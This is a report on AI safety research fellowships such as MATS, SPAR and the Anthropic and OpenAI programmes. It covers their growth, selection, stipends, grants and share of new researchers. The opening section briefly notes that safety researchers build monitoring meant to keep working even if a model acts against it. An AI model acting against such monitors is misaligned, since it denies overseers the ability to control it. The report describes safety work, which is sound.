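# Research fellowships as the route from AI safety grants to AI safety researchers

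## What is a research fellowship in AI safety, and how does it turn a grant into a researcher?

A research fellowship in AI safety is a funded programme, usually two to six months long, in which a newcomer carries out a research project under an experienced mentor. AI safety research aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways their developers never intended and cannot stop. Much of the work is experimental. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study the computations inside them, and build monitoring meant to keep working even if a model acts against it. Others do mathematics, or work on law and policy. Philanthropic donors have funded mentored fellowships since 2021. The largest in-person programme is MATS, in Berkeley and London, which began under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) as the ML Alignment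 Theory Scholars Program.

Donors came to these programmes believing that people were harder to find than money. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy (the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) would prioritise these risks. One aim was to get more people thinking about them, especially people with technical backgrounds. Karnofsky added that senior staff time was already scarcer than funds.

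In 2021 the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated in *Is effective altruism growing?* that about $46 billion was committed to effective altruism, the movement behind much early AI safety funding. The movement was spending about $420 million a year and had some 7,400 active members. These were rough guesses covering every cause, and $16.5 billion of the total was the fortune of the founders of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Without FTX, committed money had roughly tripled since 2015, about the same growth that 80,000 Hours assumed for the number of people in its illustrative figures. The claim that money had grown faster than the number of people therefore depended heavily on one fortune, though the stock of unspent money was large either way. 80,000 Hours was also thinking of people who could find good uses for large sums, run big projects or evaluate grants, whereas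 fellowships mostly train junior people. Still, the belief that the field was short of people persisted after FTX collapsed. In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the field faced a "severe talent and infrastructure bottleneck", and put fellowships at the top of their list of remedies.

### One grant, followed through MATS

Donors give money to the programme, which spends it on the fellow. Open Philanthropy funded MATS as "capacity-building", through a call for proposals that was open to organisations and individuals but not primarily meant for direct technical research. On that logic, the donor is paying mainly to develop a researcher, and any paper is secondary. According to Longterm Wiki, which copies the funder's grant records, Open Philanthropy made one such grant in October 2024, giving $709,567 to an organisation called AI Safety Support so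 that up to ten MATS mentors and scholars (MATS's old word for fellows) could continue their research. Split equally among ten people, that is about $71,000 each.

For Summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute, the rented processing power needed to train and run models. It also paid for a private room, catered meals, travel and an office. The terms have changed with nearly every cohort. MATS shortened the autumn programme to ten weeks as part of a move to three cohorts a year (MATS, 2026), raised the stipend for the winter (MATS, 2026), and has already published figures for the following summer.

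| Cohort | Main programme | Stipend | Compute budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $12,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | up to $8,000 a month (non-technical tracks) or $16,000 a month (technical) |
| Summer 2027 | 1 June to 20 August | $19,200 | $24,000 |

Between the first and third of these cohorts, the monthly stipend rose by 28% and the limit on a technical fellow's compute quadrupled. The stipend had been higher in 2022, when SERI paid $6,000 for an initial training period and $16,000 on completion, plus accommodation.

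Once funded, the programme recruits mentors, most of whom keep their jobs elsewhere. MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors on its *Summer 2026* page, and some of the mentors came from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit Redwood Research. One or more mentors and the fellows they choose form a "stream" with a shared research agenda.

Choosing those fellows used to be each stream's own business. SERI regarded mentor time as the limiting constraint, so in 2022 it had every mentor write the selection questions, and said it would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant". Summer 2026 was the first cohort with a central review, which *MATS fellow selection* (2026) describes in three stages:

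1. About 2,200 people submitted their backgrounds, picked broad research tracks and went through a screen that a language model graded.
2. MATS scored the survivors' materials against rubrics, again with a language model as grader. For the empirical track, the score combined research skills, technical execution and soft skills. About 600 applicants advanced.
3. Those applicants chose specific streams, and each stream reviewed and ranked its own. MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 or so people on a waiting list.

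That is one offer for every 18 applicants, or one for every five who reached a stream. According to the same analysis, the scores predict mentors' later ratings only weakly. The process has since changed. For Winter 2027, MATS asks all applicants to take a 20-minute reasoning test, gives empirical candidates one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill, and makes the final match using rankings from both applicants and mentors. Applicants may not use a language model to write their answers unless a form allows it, and MATS may disqualify those who break this rule.

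A fellow then works full-time, usually on a single project. Streams differ in how they choose projects. Mentors in one cybersecurity stream assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. In the stream led by Anthropic researchers, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, mentors pitch projects at the start, fellows spend about a week trying some out, and work on the assigned project begins in the second week. A biosecurity mentor in the same cohort lets fellows scope their own projects and offers two half-hour meetings a week, but does not offer help with debugging code.

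Fellows are guaranteed at least one hour a week with their mentor. That is 12 of the 480 hours in a 12-week programme, so even allowing for messages between meetings, fellows spend nearly all of their time working without the mentor present. Fellows in some streams get more time, and two or three hours a week is common at the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley. Research managers, who are MATS staff, provide some of the other support. They meet most fellows weekly, review research plans and help with stalled projects, and they may also coach fellows on productivity or job applications, but scientific guidance remains the mentor's job. Fellows write a research plan partway through the programme and present a poster at a symposium at the end.

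About two weeks after the 12-week fellowship ends, MATS starts an extension of 6 to 12 months, with a continued stipend, compute and mentorship. MATS said in January 2026 that about 75% of fellows continue into the extension, and elsewhere it reports accepting roughly 80% of those who apply, so nearly every fellow probably applies. MATS estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. A donor who funds a "12-week fellowship" is therefore paying for more than 12 weeks, since the typical fellow gets between nine and fifteen months.

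The extension used to be much less certain. For cohort 7.0, the one before Summer 2025, MATS described a four-month extension that depended largely on a mentor's endorsement and on the fellow securing outside money. From cohort 8.0, MATS lengthened it to 6 to 12 months and based the decision on the endorsement and a double-blind review of the research plan, so fellows no longer have to win a second grant to finish the work they began under the first.

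After that, the outcome depends on employers and the fellow. A safety organisation or a frontier lab (a company building the most capable models) may hire the fellow. Some fellows start their own groups. MATS cites Apollo Research, whose chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, was a fellow and has since returned as a mentor. Donors like this outcome best because it adds supervision as well as research. Other fellows leave the field, in which case the grant has paid for a project but hasn't added a researcher.

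### Other kinds of programme

Skills courses come before fellowships and require little or no original research. ARENA, an in-person course in London, trains people in machine-learning engineering for safety work for several weeks. BlueDot Impact teaches technical safety and governance online, and ML4Good runs short bootcamps around the world. MATS describes its ideal applicant as someone who already knows what a BlueDot course covers, so these courses prepare people for fellowships more than they compete with them.

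SPAR matches mentors with people who do part-time research remotely, alongside a degree or a job. Nobody has to move or get a visa, and the programme does not have to house anyone. The drawback is less contact with mentors and peers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a survey of what the field has published about hiring, suggests that fewer participants may stay in AI safety after short or remote programmes, but it has no figures for such programmes.

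Governance fellowships work in much the same way, except that fellows write a policy paper or strategic analysis instead of running experiments. GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) and IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) both run them, and ERA, in Cambridge, takes governance projects alongside technical ones. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts roughly 15 to 20 programmes that prepare people for policy work and gives a rough guess that several hundred fellows finish them each year. Moving from a fellowship to a job is harder in governance, since some government posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and many require living in Washington or Brussels.

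Some AI companies fund fellowships themselves, without a donor. Anthropic began with a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows and says it has had more than 200 since early 2025. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it offered $3,850 a week for four months, plus about $15,000 a month for compute. The weekly stipend is about three times MATS's for the same summer, although MATS also provides room and board. Anthropic doesn't promise fellows a job, but over 35% of past fellows have joined the company full-time, so the programme also serves as a way to recruit staff. Anthropic Fellows no longer necessarily work on safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* lists tracks in reinforcement learning and in machine-learning systems and performance alongside the safety track.

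OpenAI (2026) announced its own Safety Fellowship on 6 April 2026. The pilot runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get a monthly stipend, compute support and OpenAI mentors, and must produce a substantial output such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They receive credits for OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. Anthropic's fellows likewise work mainly with open models and public interfaces. Both companies use the Berkeley workspace of Constellation, a research centre that also handles applications for Anthropic's programme.

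### The alternatives: a PhD, a job or a personal grant

A doctorate gives a student years with a supervisor and a credential that employers everywhere recognise, but it is slow. Someone who started a five-year PhD when MATS opened in late 2021 would be finishing about now, and Berger and Oehlsen say the field has to be built "on a deadline". MATS tells people who mainly want an academic credential to consider going elsewhere. But the two routes overlap, because MATS generally looks for postgraduate-level research experience, and for many fellows the programme supplements a degree.

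A direct job is the quickest way into AI safety research, but most newcomers can't get one. In interviews reported in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, hiring managers told John Teichman of MATS that there are too few experienced researchers to supervise many juniors, so they strongly favor people who can already work independently. With a fellowship, a donor pays for a newcomer's first months of supervised research instead of the employer. The employer can then judge the newcomer on several months of research, which is probably better evidence than an interview.

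The closest alternative is a personal career-transition grant, which pays an individual to study or do research alone for a while. Coefficient Giving also funds these grants, which Longterm Wiki records as "career development and transition support". The recipient has to find a research question, a mentor and colleagues. *There should be more AI safety orgs* calls independent research "a band-aid", arguing that funding for it is hard to get and that many people work better in a team.

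SERI's reasoning in 2022 explains why a donor might prefer a fellowship to a personal grant. SERI argued that many potential researchers had the talent but were held back by ordinary obstacles, such as a lack of mentors, peers to discuss research with, time, or tolerance for risk. A personal grant gives them time and perhaps removes some of the risk. A fellowship tries to address all four obstacles, although the 2022 version handled risk badly. Participants had to get through a two-week trial before the main programme, and a commenter on SERI's announcement objected that this would put off the cautious people it hoped to attract, since a student whose summer plans fell through in July would have few alternatives. By summer 2026, MATS had dropped the trial from its schedule, and the next cut came after the full 12 weeks, when fellows were selected for the extension.

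## How fast did the fellowships grow, and what did funders pay for it?

MATS began in the winter of 2021–22 with five participants. Ryan Kidd, one of the five and now the programme's co-executive director, described the pilot to Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety*. The organisers picked all five from the same introductory AI safety course. They read together online, part-time, for six weeks and then spent about two months on research projects. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger was the first mentor.

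### MATS from 2021 to 2026

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2021–22 (pilot) | 5 | 1 | – |
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | about 94 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | – |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | – |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 to 23 | 429 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2024–25 | about 80 | – | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2026 | about 100 | – | 1,296 |
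| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 2,210 |

The MATS cohort grew 3.9-fold, or about 40% a year, between Summer 2022, which MATS calls its first full-scale programme, and Summer 2026. The number of mentors grew 14-fold over the same four years. Measured from the pilot, the cohort grew 24-fold, from 5 fellows to 120, but that mostly reflects how small the pilot was, so Summer 2022 is a fairer starting point.

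MATS grew in jumps. Its second full-scale cohort had 58 fellows, nearly double the previous intake. The next two cohorts were about the same size, with 60 fellows in Summer 2023, according to MATS staff, and 63 the following winter. Intake then rose to about 90 in Summer 2024, according to MATS's *Guang-Yuan Hao*, a profile of one of that summer's fellows. After a smaller winter cohort, it reached 98 in Summer 2025.

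Some of these numbers are rough. The 80 for Winter 2024–25 is the number of places MATS expected to fill, according to *MATS mentor selection*. The 100 for Winter 2026 is the usual cohort size Kidd quoted while raising money for the 2026 programmes. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues counted 20 mentors in the summary of *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* but named 23 later in the report. The cohorts through Summer 2025 sum to about 485 fellows, but Kidd counted 446 alumni, perhaps because some people came back for a second cohort.

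After the pilot, MATS ran one cohort every summer and one every winter, so all its growth up to Summer 2026 came from bigger cohorts. Yearly intake grew from 89 fellows in Summer 2022 and the following winter to about 198 in Summer 2025 and the following winter. That is a 2.2-fold increase in three years, or about 30% a year.

More frequent cohorts began to matter only in autumn 2026, when MATS (2026) moved to three a year. If each cohort had 120 fellows, three would make 360 a year, 50% more than two, but the autumn cohort could well be smaller. Not all the extra places would go to researchers, because MATS also opened a track that autumn for people who want to found organisations or do field-building (bringing people, skills and institutions into the field).

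### How many people applied

Applications rose much faster than places. Kidd gave an acceptance rate of 33% for Summer 2022, which implies about 94 applicants for the 31 places. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 applicants for Summer 2026. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that fellow applications grew by a factor of 1.8 each year.

Growth had probably slowed by 2026. The total for Summer 2026 was 2,210 applications, 52% more than the 1,454 in the table for Summer 2025, but the two totals seem to count different things. In a comment under the same post, Kidd said that MATS accepted about 7% of the people who completed every stage for Summer 2025, and 4.3% of everyone who entered the first stage. With 98 fellows, those rates imply about 1,400 and 2,280 applicants respectively, so the 1,454 probably counts only people who completed every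 stage. MATS centralised its selection the following year, and the 2,210 appears to include everyone who finished the first stage. If so, it should be compared with roughly 2,280 for Summer 2025, and the number of applicants hardly changed between the two summers.

MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the Summer 2026 applicants, or about 26%, said they had applied to an earlier cohort. Adding up applications across cohorts would therefore overstate the number of people who have applied.

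MATS's data give little support to its analysts' view that there is a slow shift towards applicants with fewer formal credentials. The share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% in Summer 2024 to 28% in Winter 2026, then fell to 8% in Summer 2026. But the Summer 2026 shares add up to only 75%, compared with about 100% for every earlier cohort, so missing answers could account for most of the fall. The share with a bachelor's degree also fell over the period, from 44% to 35%.

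### When money set the size of a cohort

The link between funding and places is clearest in the year when MATS stayed at about 60 fellows. In Winter 2023–24, mentors wanted more fellows than MATS could afford. Rocket and colleagues report that its executives gave each place to the mentor for whom one more fellow seemed most valuable, so an experienced mentor might get a fourth fellow before a newer one got a first. MATS also wanted to give a programming test to everyone who applied to an empirical mentor, but it could pay to test only 20 to 32% of each mentor's applicants.

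MATS found some of the money by cutting the fellows' stipend, which had been $40 an hour in Summer 2023. In a survey, former fellows said they would have accepted $2,160 a month on average, and 35% said they would have come for nothing. MATS and its partner settled on $4,800 a month, or $30 an hour, which would have satisfied 85% of those surveyed. The cut made room for about 18 more fellows, more than a quarter of the cohort.

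Rocket and colleagues acknowledge that a survey like this can't reach people who stayed away because the pay was too low, though they had heard of one person whom the lower stipend put off. They also point out that former fellows, unlike applicants, already knew how useful the programme had been to them. Still, the decision makes sense for an organisation that was turning away people it considered talented. By Winter 2027 the stipend will be $6,400 a month, a third higher than in 2023–24. A programme still short of money for places would probably not raise pay that much.

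According to Rocket and colleagues, the funding for a cohort was also "somewhat determined by funders' enthusiasm for the mentors". Partly for this reason, MATS chose its mentors first and then selected fellows to suit them. It spent most of its money on the next cohort, so a larger grant led to more fellows within months.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for MATS

Open Philanthropy's grants to MATS are hard to add up because the money went through several organisations. MATS became an independent non-profit only around Summer 2024. Before that, it was a joint project that received its grants through two other non-profits, AI Safety Support and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI).

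Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support $1,538,000 for the third cohort, in Winter 2022–23. For the fourth, it gave AI Safety Support $1,240,840 and made a separate grant to BERI. A later pair of grants to BERI, worth $2,641,368, probably paid for the fifth cohort. They came after a June 2023 grant to BERI, and in its 2024 grants Open Philanthropy refers back to support in November 2023.

Open Philanthropy's two 2024 grants for MATS cohorts 6.0 and 7.0 are most likely separate payments for different costs, not a single award entered twice. *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) lists $2,381,609, awarded in May, and *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) lists $3,382,029, awarded in June. Rocket and colleagues explain that AI Safety Support paid the stipends, while MATS provided offices and housing and reimbursed fellows for travel and computing.

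Per fellow, the grants come to about what one stipend would cost. For Winter 2023–24, AI Safety Support received $732,631, or $11,629 for each of the 63 fellows. At $30 an hour, that covers 388 hours, just under ten full-time weeks, which was the programme's usual length at the time. Its 2024 grant comes to about $14,000 for each of roughly 170 fellows.

Open Philanthropy made two grants totalling $2,321,550 for research during the Winter 2024–25 cohort. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* (2024) lists a $660,000 grant for the same purpose. Good Ventures funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving, so this is almost certainly one of those two grants, and the table below counts it once.

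| Cohort | To AI Safety Support | To BERI or MATS Research | Total | Per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | $1,538,000 | – | $1.5 million | $27,000 |
| Summer 2023 | $1,240,840 | separate BERI grant, not included | at least $1.2 million | at least $21,000 |
| Winter 2023–24 | $732,631 | $2,641,368 | $3.4 million | $54,000 |
| Summer 2024 and Winter 2024–25 | $2,381,609 | $5,703,579 | $8.1 million | $48,000 |

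These grants come to about $14.2 million for some 350 fellows, or $41,000 each. The true figure is higher because the total leaves out the BERI grant for Summer 2023 and the October 2024 grant that let up to ten mentors and fellows continue their research. The amount per fellow seems to have doubled after 2023, but the early totals are too incomplete to be sure.

In May 2025 Open Philanthropy reportedly gave MATS a further $23.6 million over two years. That figure is less certain than the ones in the table, which come from Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' grant pages. If it is right, MATS's funding rose by 46%, from about $8.1 million for the two cohorts of 2024–25 to $11.8 million a year, while its yearly intake rose by about 16%, from 170 to 198. Part of the difference probably paid for the longer extension that MATS introduced at about that time.

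Open Philanthropy was also paying MATS to decide which research deserved support. Kidd told Haimes that MATS had tried from the start to learn how the funder made decisions and then do it better. It formed a committee to choose mentors, made up of experts the funder would have consulted anyway. The funder liked the system and gave more. Haimes suggested that it might be a warning sign if a programme chose mentors to suit its funder. Kidd rejected that description, saying that the funder's staff used to discuss research directions with MATS a good deal, but that MATS had chosen mentors without consulting them for at least two and a half years.

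Both may be right. A committee drawn from a funder's advisers will tend to choose what the funder would have chosen, even if nobody asks it to. Smaller donors don't do much to offset this either. Kidd said funders such as Longview Philanthropy were choosier about the research they supported through MATS, because they were looking for gaps Coefficient Giving had left and had trouble finding any.

### The cost of one fellow

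When Kidd was raising money for 2026, each additional fellow cost $40,800. That figure probably covers only the main programme. The stipend and compute budget for Summer 2026 came to $27,000 per fellow, which leaves $13,800 for housing and everything else.

For fellows who continue after Autumn 2026, MATS arranges $7,680 a month for stipend and housing and $8,000 a month for compute. A six-month extension therefore costs $94,080, more than the programme itself. Funding both would cost a donor about $135,000 per fellow, minus any unused compute, or about $229,000 if the extension lasted 12 months.

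For a cohort of 120 fellows, the main programme would cost $4.9 million, and the extension would cost up to $8.5 million if three-quarters of them stayed for six more months. The maximum total of $13.4 million is more than a full year of the reported 2025 grant, and MATS now plans three cohorts a year. Either fellows leave much of their compute budget unspent, or MATS has found more money than that grant provided. Kidd described MATS as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" but was asking other donors to help pay for the larger cohorts, the new autumn programme and a residency of one to two years for senior researchers.

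### SPAR, Kairos and the smaller programmes

SPAR grew faster than MATS and spent less on each participant. Shortly before the Winter 2026 cohort, Kidd put SPAR's latest intake at about 300, three times that of MATS, and pointed out that a remote, part-time programme with no stipend is easier to expand. Later in 2026, Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, expected to accept well over 500 people in a single round. SPAR had grown fivefold since Kairos took it over, sometime after mid-2024.

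Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Many of the new applications were weaker, according to Kairos, though the number of strong ones also rose, more slowly. Many applicants said that recent events, such as the appearance of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, had sparked their interest. MATS's Summer 2026 figures cover people who applied before that programme began in June, so the figures may not include much of this increase.

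Coefficient Giving granted Kairos $50 million over two years, which Kairos calls one of the funder's largest commitments to AI safety field-building. This is about three and a half times the total of $14.2 million that Open Philanthropy granted MATS for five cohorts. Kairos had three employees in January 2026 and 12 when it announced the grant, and it aimed for 18 by the end of the year. Even if all 18 earned $270,000, the top of the range in its job advertisements, salaries would come to $4.9 million a year, about a fifth of the grant's yearly average.

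SPAR will get some of the rest. Kairos wants to hire research managers to help its less experienced mentors, and it no longer plans to minimise spending on things like compute. That should make each place more expensive and perhaps better. But much of the money will go to other things, including university groups, short workshops, a shared database of promising candidates and an incubator for new organisations. In April 2026 Kairos had argued that AI safety had a greater shortage of generalists, who run projects and organisations, than of researchers. So it would be a mistake to treat the $50 million as money for research fellowships and divide it by the number of SPAR participants.

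Grants to other programmes were much smaller. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.04 million for ARENA, an engineering course in London, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* (2025). Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) lists three more grants, worth $1.69 million in all, to PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), which used them for a summer fellowship where academics look for parallels between natural and artificial intelligence that might help with safety. Pivotal, a fellowship in London, reportedly grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, faster than MATS but from a much smaller base.

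### How many fellows finish in a year

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which draws on material collected in late April, gives the only broad estimate for 2026. It puts the number of people finishing research fellowships that year at 2,000 to 2,500. The figure appears in a discussion of technical research. Adding the separate guess for governance fellowships could count some people twice, because some programmes take both kinds of fellow.

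The estimate is a forecast of people completing programmes, and those programmes vary widely. MATS would supply roughly 340 of them at most, with about 100 fellows in winter, 120 in summer and perhaps as many again in autumn. SPAR runs a round about every six months, so at 300 to 500 people a round it would produce 600 to 1,000 a year. If the estimate includes SPAR, a quarter to half of the total could be part-time, remote participants. Someone who completed SPAR in the spring and MATS in the autumn would count twice. The estimate also predates SPAR's expected intake of more than 500, so it may be too low in that respect.

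Even allowing generously for double counting, the number is large for such a small field. In their retrospective on Winter 2023–24, Rocket and colleagues put the number of technical AI safety researchers at about 500. Two years later, the fellowships expected to graduate four or five times that many people in a single year. They could probably have taken more people, since *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that many fellowships admit fewer than they have room for, even though some get thousands of applicants.

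## Were fellowships the main way that new money became new staff?

Fellowships were not the main route in dollar terms. They received a small share of the new money, and most of the largest grants went to organisations that employ researchers. Fellowships may still have supplied many of the people those organisations hired, since training someone costs far less than employing them for years. Nobody seems to have published the share of recent hires at safety organisations who had done a fellowship, which would settle the question.

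### Where the money went

According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building combined in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Other donors are growing too. The figures below, except those in Coefficient Giving's row, are rough estimates based on public statements, and some money may be counted twice because funders give through one another.

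| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |
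| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |

On these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the money in 2025 and will supply a little under 60% in 2026. The Longview estimate is twice the growth in Longview's running total over the first half of the year, so it could be far off.

MATS's reported 2025 grant, $23.6 million over two years, equals 6.7% of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. One year of the grant, $11.8 million, equals 3.4%, but the two-year figure is probably the better comparison because commitments can cover several years of spending.

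Other fellowships add little. Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, gave $2,344,072 to ERA for its 2025 fellowships and $1,647,005 to the London Initiative for Safe AI, which provides office space for several programmes. Adding the 2025 grants to ARENA and PIBBSS brings the total to about $30 million, just under 9% of the year's commitments. The true share was higher because this total leaves out GovAI and Astra, among others.

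Field-building as a whole received much more. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team wrote in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that the team gave away over $150 million in 2025. Most of its work now concerns AI, so field-building may account for as much as two-fifths of the $351 million. But the team's biggest grantees also include 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, BlueDot, FAR.AI's events and Tarbell, which trains journalists. It's reasonable to argue that field-building was one of the two or three main uses of the new money, but much harder to argue that research fellowships were.

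The 2026 grants went even more heavily to employers. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. This is its largest AI safety grant, enough to fund MATS at the 2025 rate for more than 13 years. Its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The funder also approved an initial $10 million for the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

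If MATS's only funding were its 2025 grant, its yearly funding would be about 1% of Coefficient Giving's 2026 total. The $50 million for Kairos raises the share going to field-building, but only part of that increase goes to fellowships.

### How many people joined the field

Stephen McAleese has made the most detailed public count of people working in AI safety, measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time workers count as one. For 2022, McAleese estimated about 300 FTEs in technical research and 100 in other work, such as governance and advocacy. By September 2025, the estimates were about 600 and 500, or 1,100 in total. Some of the increase is due to the later count listing more organisations.

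McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then made an intuitive guess at the number of full-time-equivalent staff in each from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. A curve fitted to the technical data grows by 21% a year, while the doubling from 300 to 600 implies growth of 26% a year.

The 21% figure captures growth from the founding of new organisations, but not from hiring at existing ones. McAleese gave each organisation its present headcount for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it opened. If an existing team tripled in size, this method would also triple its headcount for every earlier year, and the curve would show no growth.

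Some existing teams were growing at about that speed. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from around the start of 2026, Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and that FAR.AI, a non-profit, was doubling. The field was probably growing faster than 21% a year, but we can't estimate how much faster from two fast-growing teams.

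The revised version of McAleese's list includes about 620 technical FTEs, 243 of them at organisations that opened in 2023 or later. The largest of these organisations were the UK's AI Security Institute (50 FTEs), which the British government funds, the non-profit evaluator METR (31), and the interpretability company Goodfire (29), which investors back. The AI Security Institute and Goodfire together account for about a third of the 243, so a good deal of the new staff never depended on philanthropic money, whether or not they had held a fellowship.

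Several people objected to the count when McAleese published it. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley argued that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. This would miss many academics, including people who work on safety full-time but don't use the label. The researcher also said that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 McAleese had listed, and that several Chinese institutes were missing. McAleese largely accepted the point about academics.

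Some errors made the total too high. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed there did relevant work. Another commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen between the two versions, and suggested that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low. This argument is weaker than it looks, because McAleese's change of method would have raised the past figures anyway. Still, the total is more likely too low than too high.

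Publication figures support the same conclusion. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of safety, ethics and race research at AI conferences, found 34 safety papers at its chosen venues in 2020, 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025. The 2025 total is more than two papers for every technical FTE on McAleese's list. It can't be converted into a number of researchers, because papers have several authors, who may each write several papers. Some of the papers may have little to do with catastrophic risk. But an eightfold rise in two years would be hard to explain if the listed organisations were doing nearly all the work.

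### Could MATS account for all the growth?

MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. If that applies to all 446, about 357 people do. McAleese's technical total rose by only about 300 between 2022 and 2025. Taken literally, these figures would mean that MATS alone produced more than the whole increase, without counting anyone from SPAR, ERA, Pivotal or a university.

The two numbers don't have to match. McAleese's increase is a net figure, so a fellow who replaces someone leaving the field adds nothing to it. MATS alumni may be doing doctorates or working independently or for employers that McAleese didn't list, and some work in governance. Others were already safety researchers when they joined MATS. MATS also counts anyone in AI safety or security, which may be a wider category than McAleese's.

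MATS's share of staff also depends on the size of the field. Assuming all 357 alumni did technical work, they would make up 30% of a field of 1,200 technical researchers, the top of the range McAleese's critic suggested for 2025, or 60% of a field of 600. That range is too wide to show whether MATS was the main source of staff, but it was a big one under either assumption.

### Paying for a job and supplying the person who does it

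Donors often fund the same person twice, first through a fellowship and then through a research organisation. One person Bergal describes joined a reading group at Harvard, met Redwood's Buck Shlegeris at a retreat, did MATS at Redwood, then took time off university to stay on there. A fellowship grant would pay for the first few months of such a career, and the much larger grants to Redwood would pay for the years after that.

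Epoch AI gives a rough idea of how much staff cost compared with fellowships. It had about 25 staff in McAleese's count, and it is roughly tripling its capacity with the help of the $68 million grant. If that means 75 staff, the grant provides about $300,000 per person per year, including compute and all other expenses. If every new researcher first did a $135,000 fellowship, roughly the price of a MATS place with a six-month extension, and then worked for three years at a total cost of $300,000 a year, fellowships would receive 13% of the money even though all the staff had come through them.

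The 9% budget share in 2025 is therefore consistent with fellowships supplying most new researchers, or with their supplying few if many fellows left or would have found jobs anyway.

Grants can also grow without adding staff. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger compute budgets and higher salaries, which may be good uses of money but don't in themselves add researchers. The Redwood grant comes to at least $35 million a year, and McAleese estimated that Redwood had 10 FTEs in 2025. Even if Redwood was larger than that, it would have to grow a great deal before salaries could take up most of the money.

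### Did the people hired come through fellowships?

Bergal's team ran the largest relevant survey in 2023, asking people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or were likely to, what had influenced their careers. The 329 respondents included staff at AI labs and safety organisations and promising early-career people. Of all respondents, 25% named a university group among their top four influences, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and only six people, or 2%, named SERI MATS.

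The survey result is weaker evidence against fellowships than it appears. Fewer than 160 people had been through MATS by the autumn of 2023, and many respondents must have started their careers before it existed. The survey also covered risks other than AI, and it asked what had influenced people, not how they got their jobs. Someone could have become interested in the field through a student group and later found a job through MATS.

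The eight career stories that Bergal published with the survey are consistent with this. Four of the eight people had done a mentored research fellowship, and all four were interested in AI safety before they started it. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, received a book about superintelligence in his first week of university in 2015, and was doing safety research on a personal grant before he joined MATS. One of the other four started by helping to teach a Redwood bootcamp, which led to an internship at Redwood and later a job with someone he had met there. Bergal chose people whose work she admires and whose careers field-building had often helped, so the stories don't show what share of the field did a fellowship.

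A little evidence comes from an online argument about where one employer, METR, found its staff. A commenter sketched the earlier careers of 14 employees. Two had held summer research fellowships at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Others had done doctorates, worked at OpenAI, made grants or run student groups. But the commenter was listing people with a long history in the field, so recent hires from MATS would be missing.

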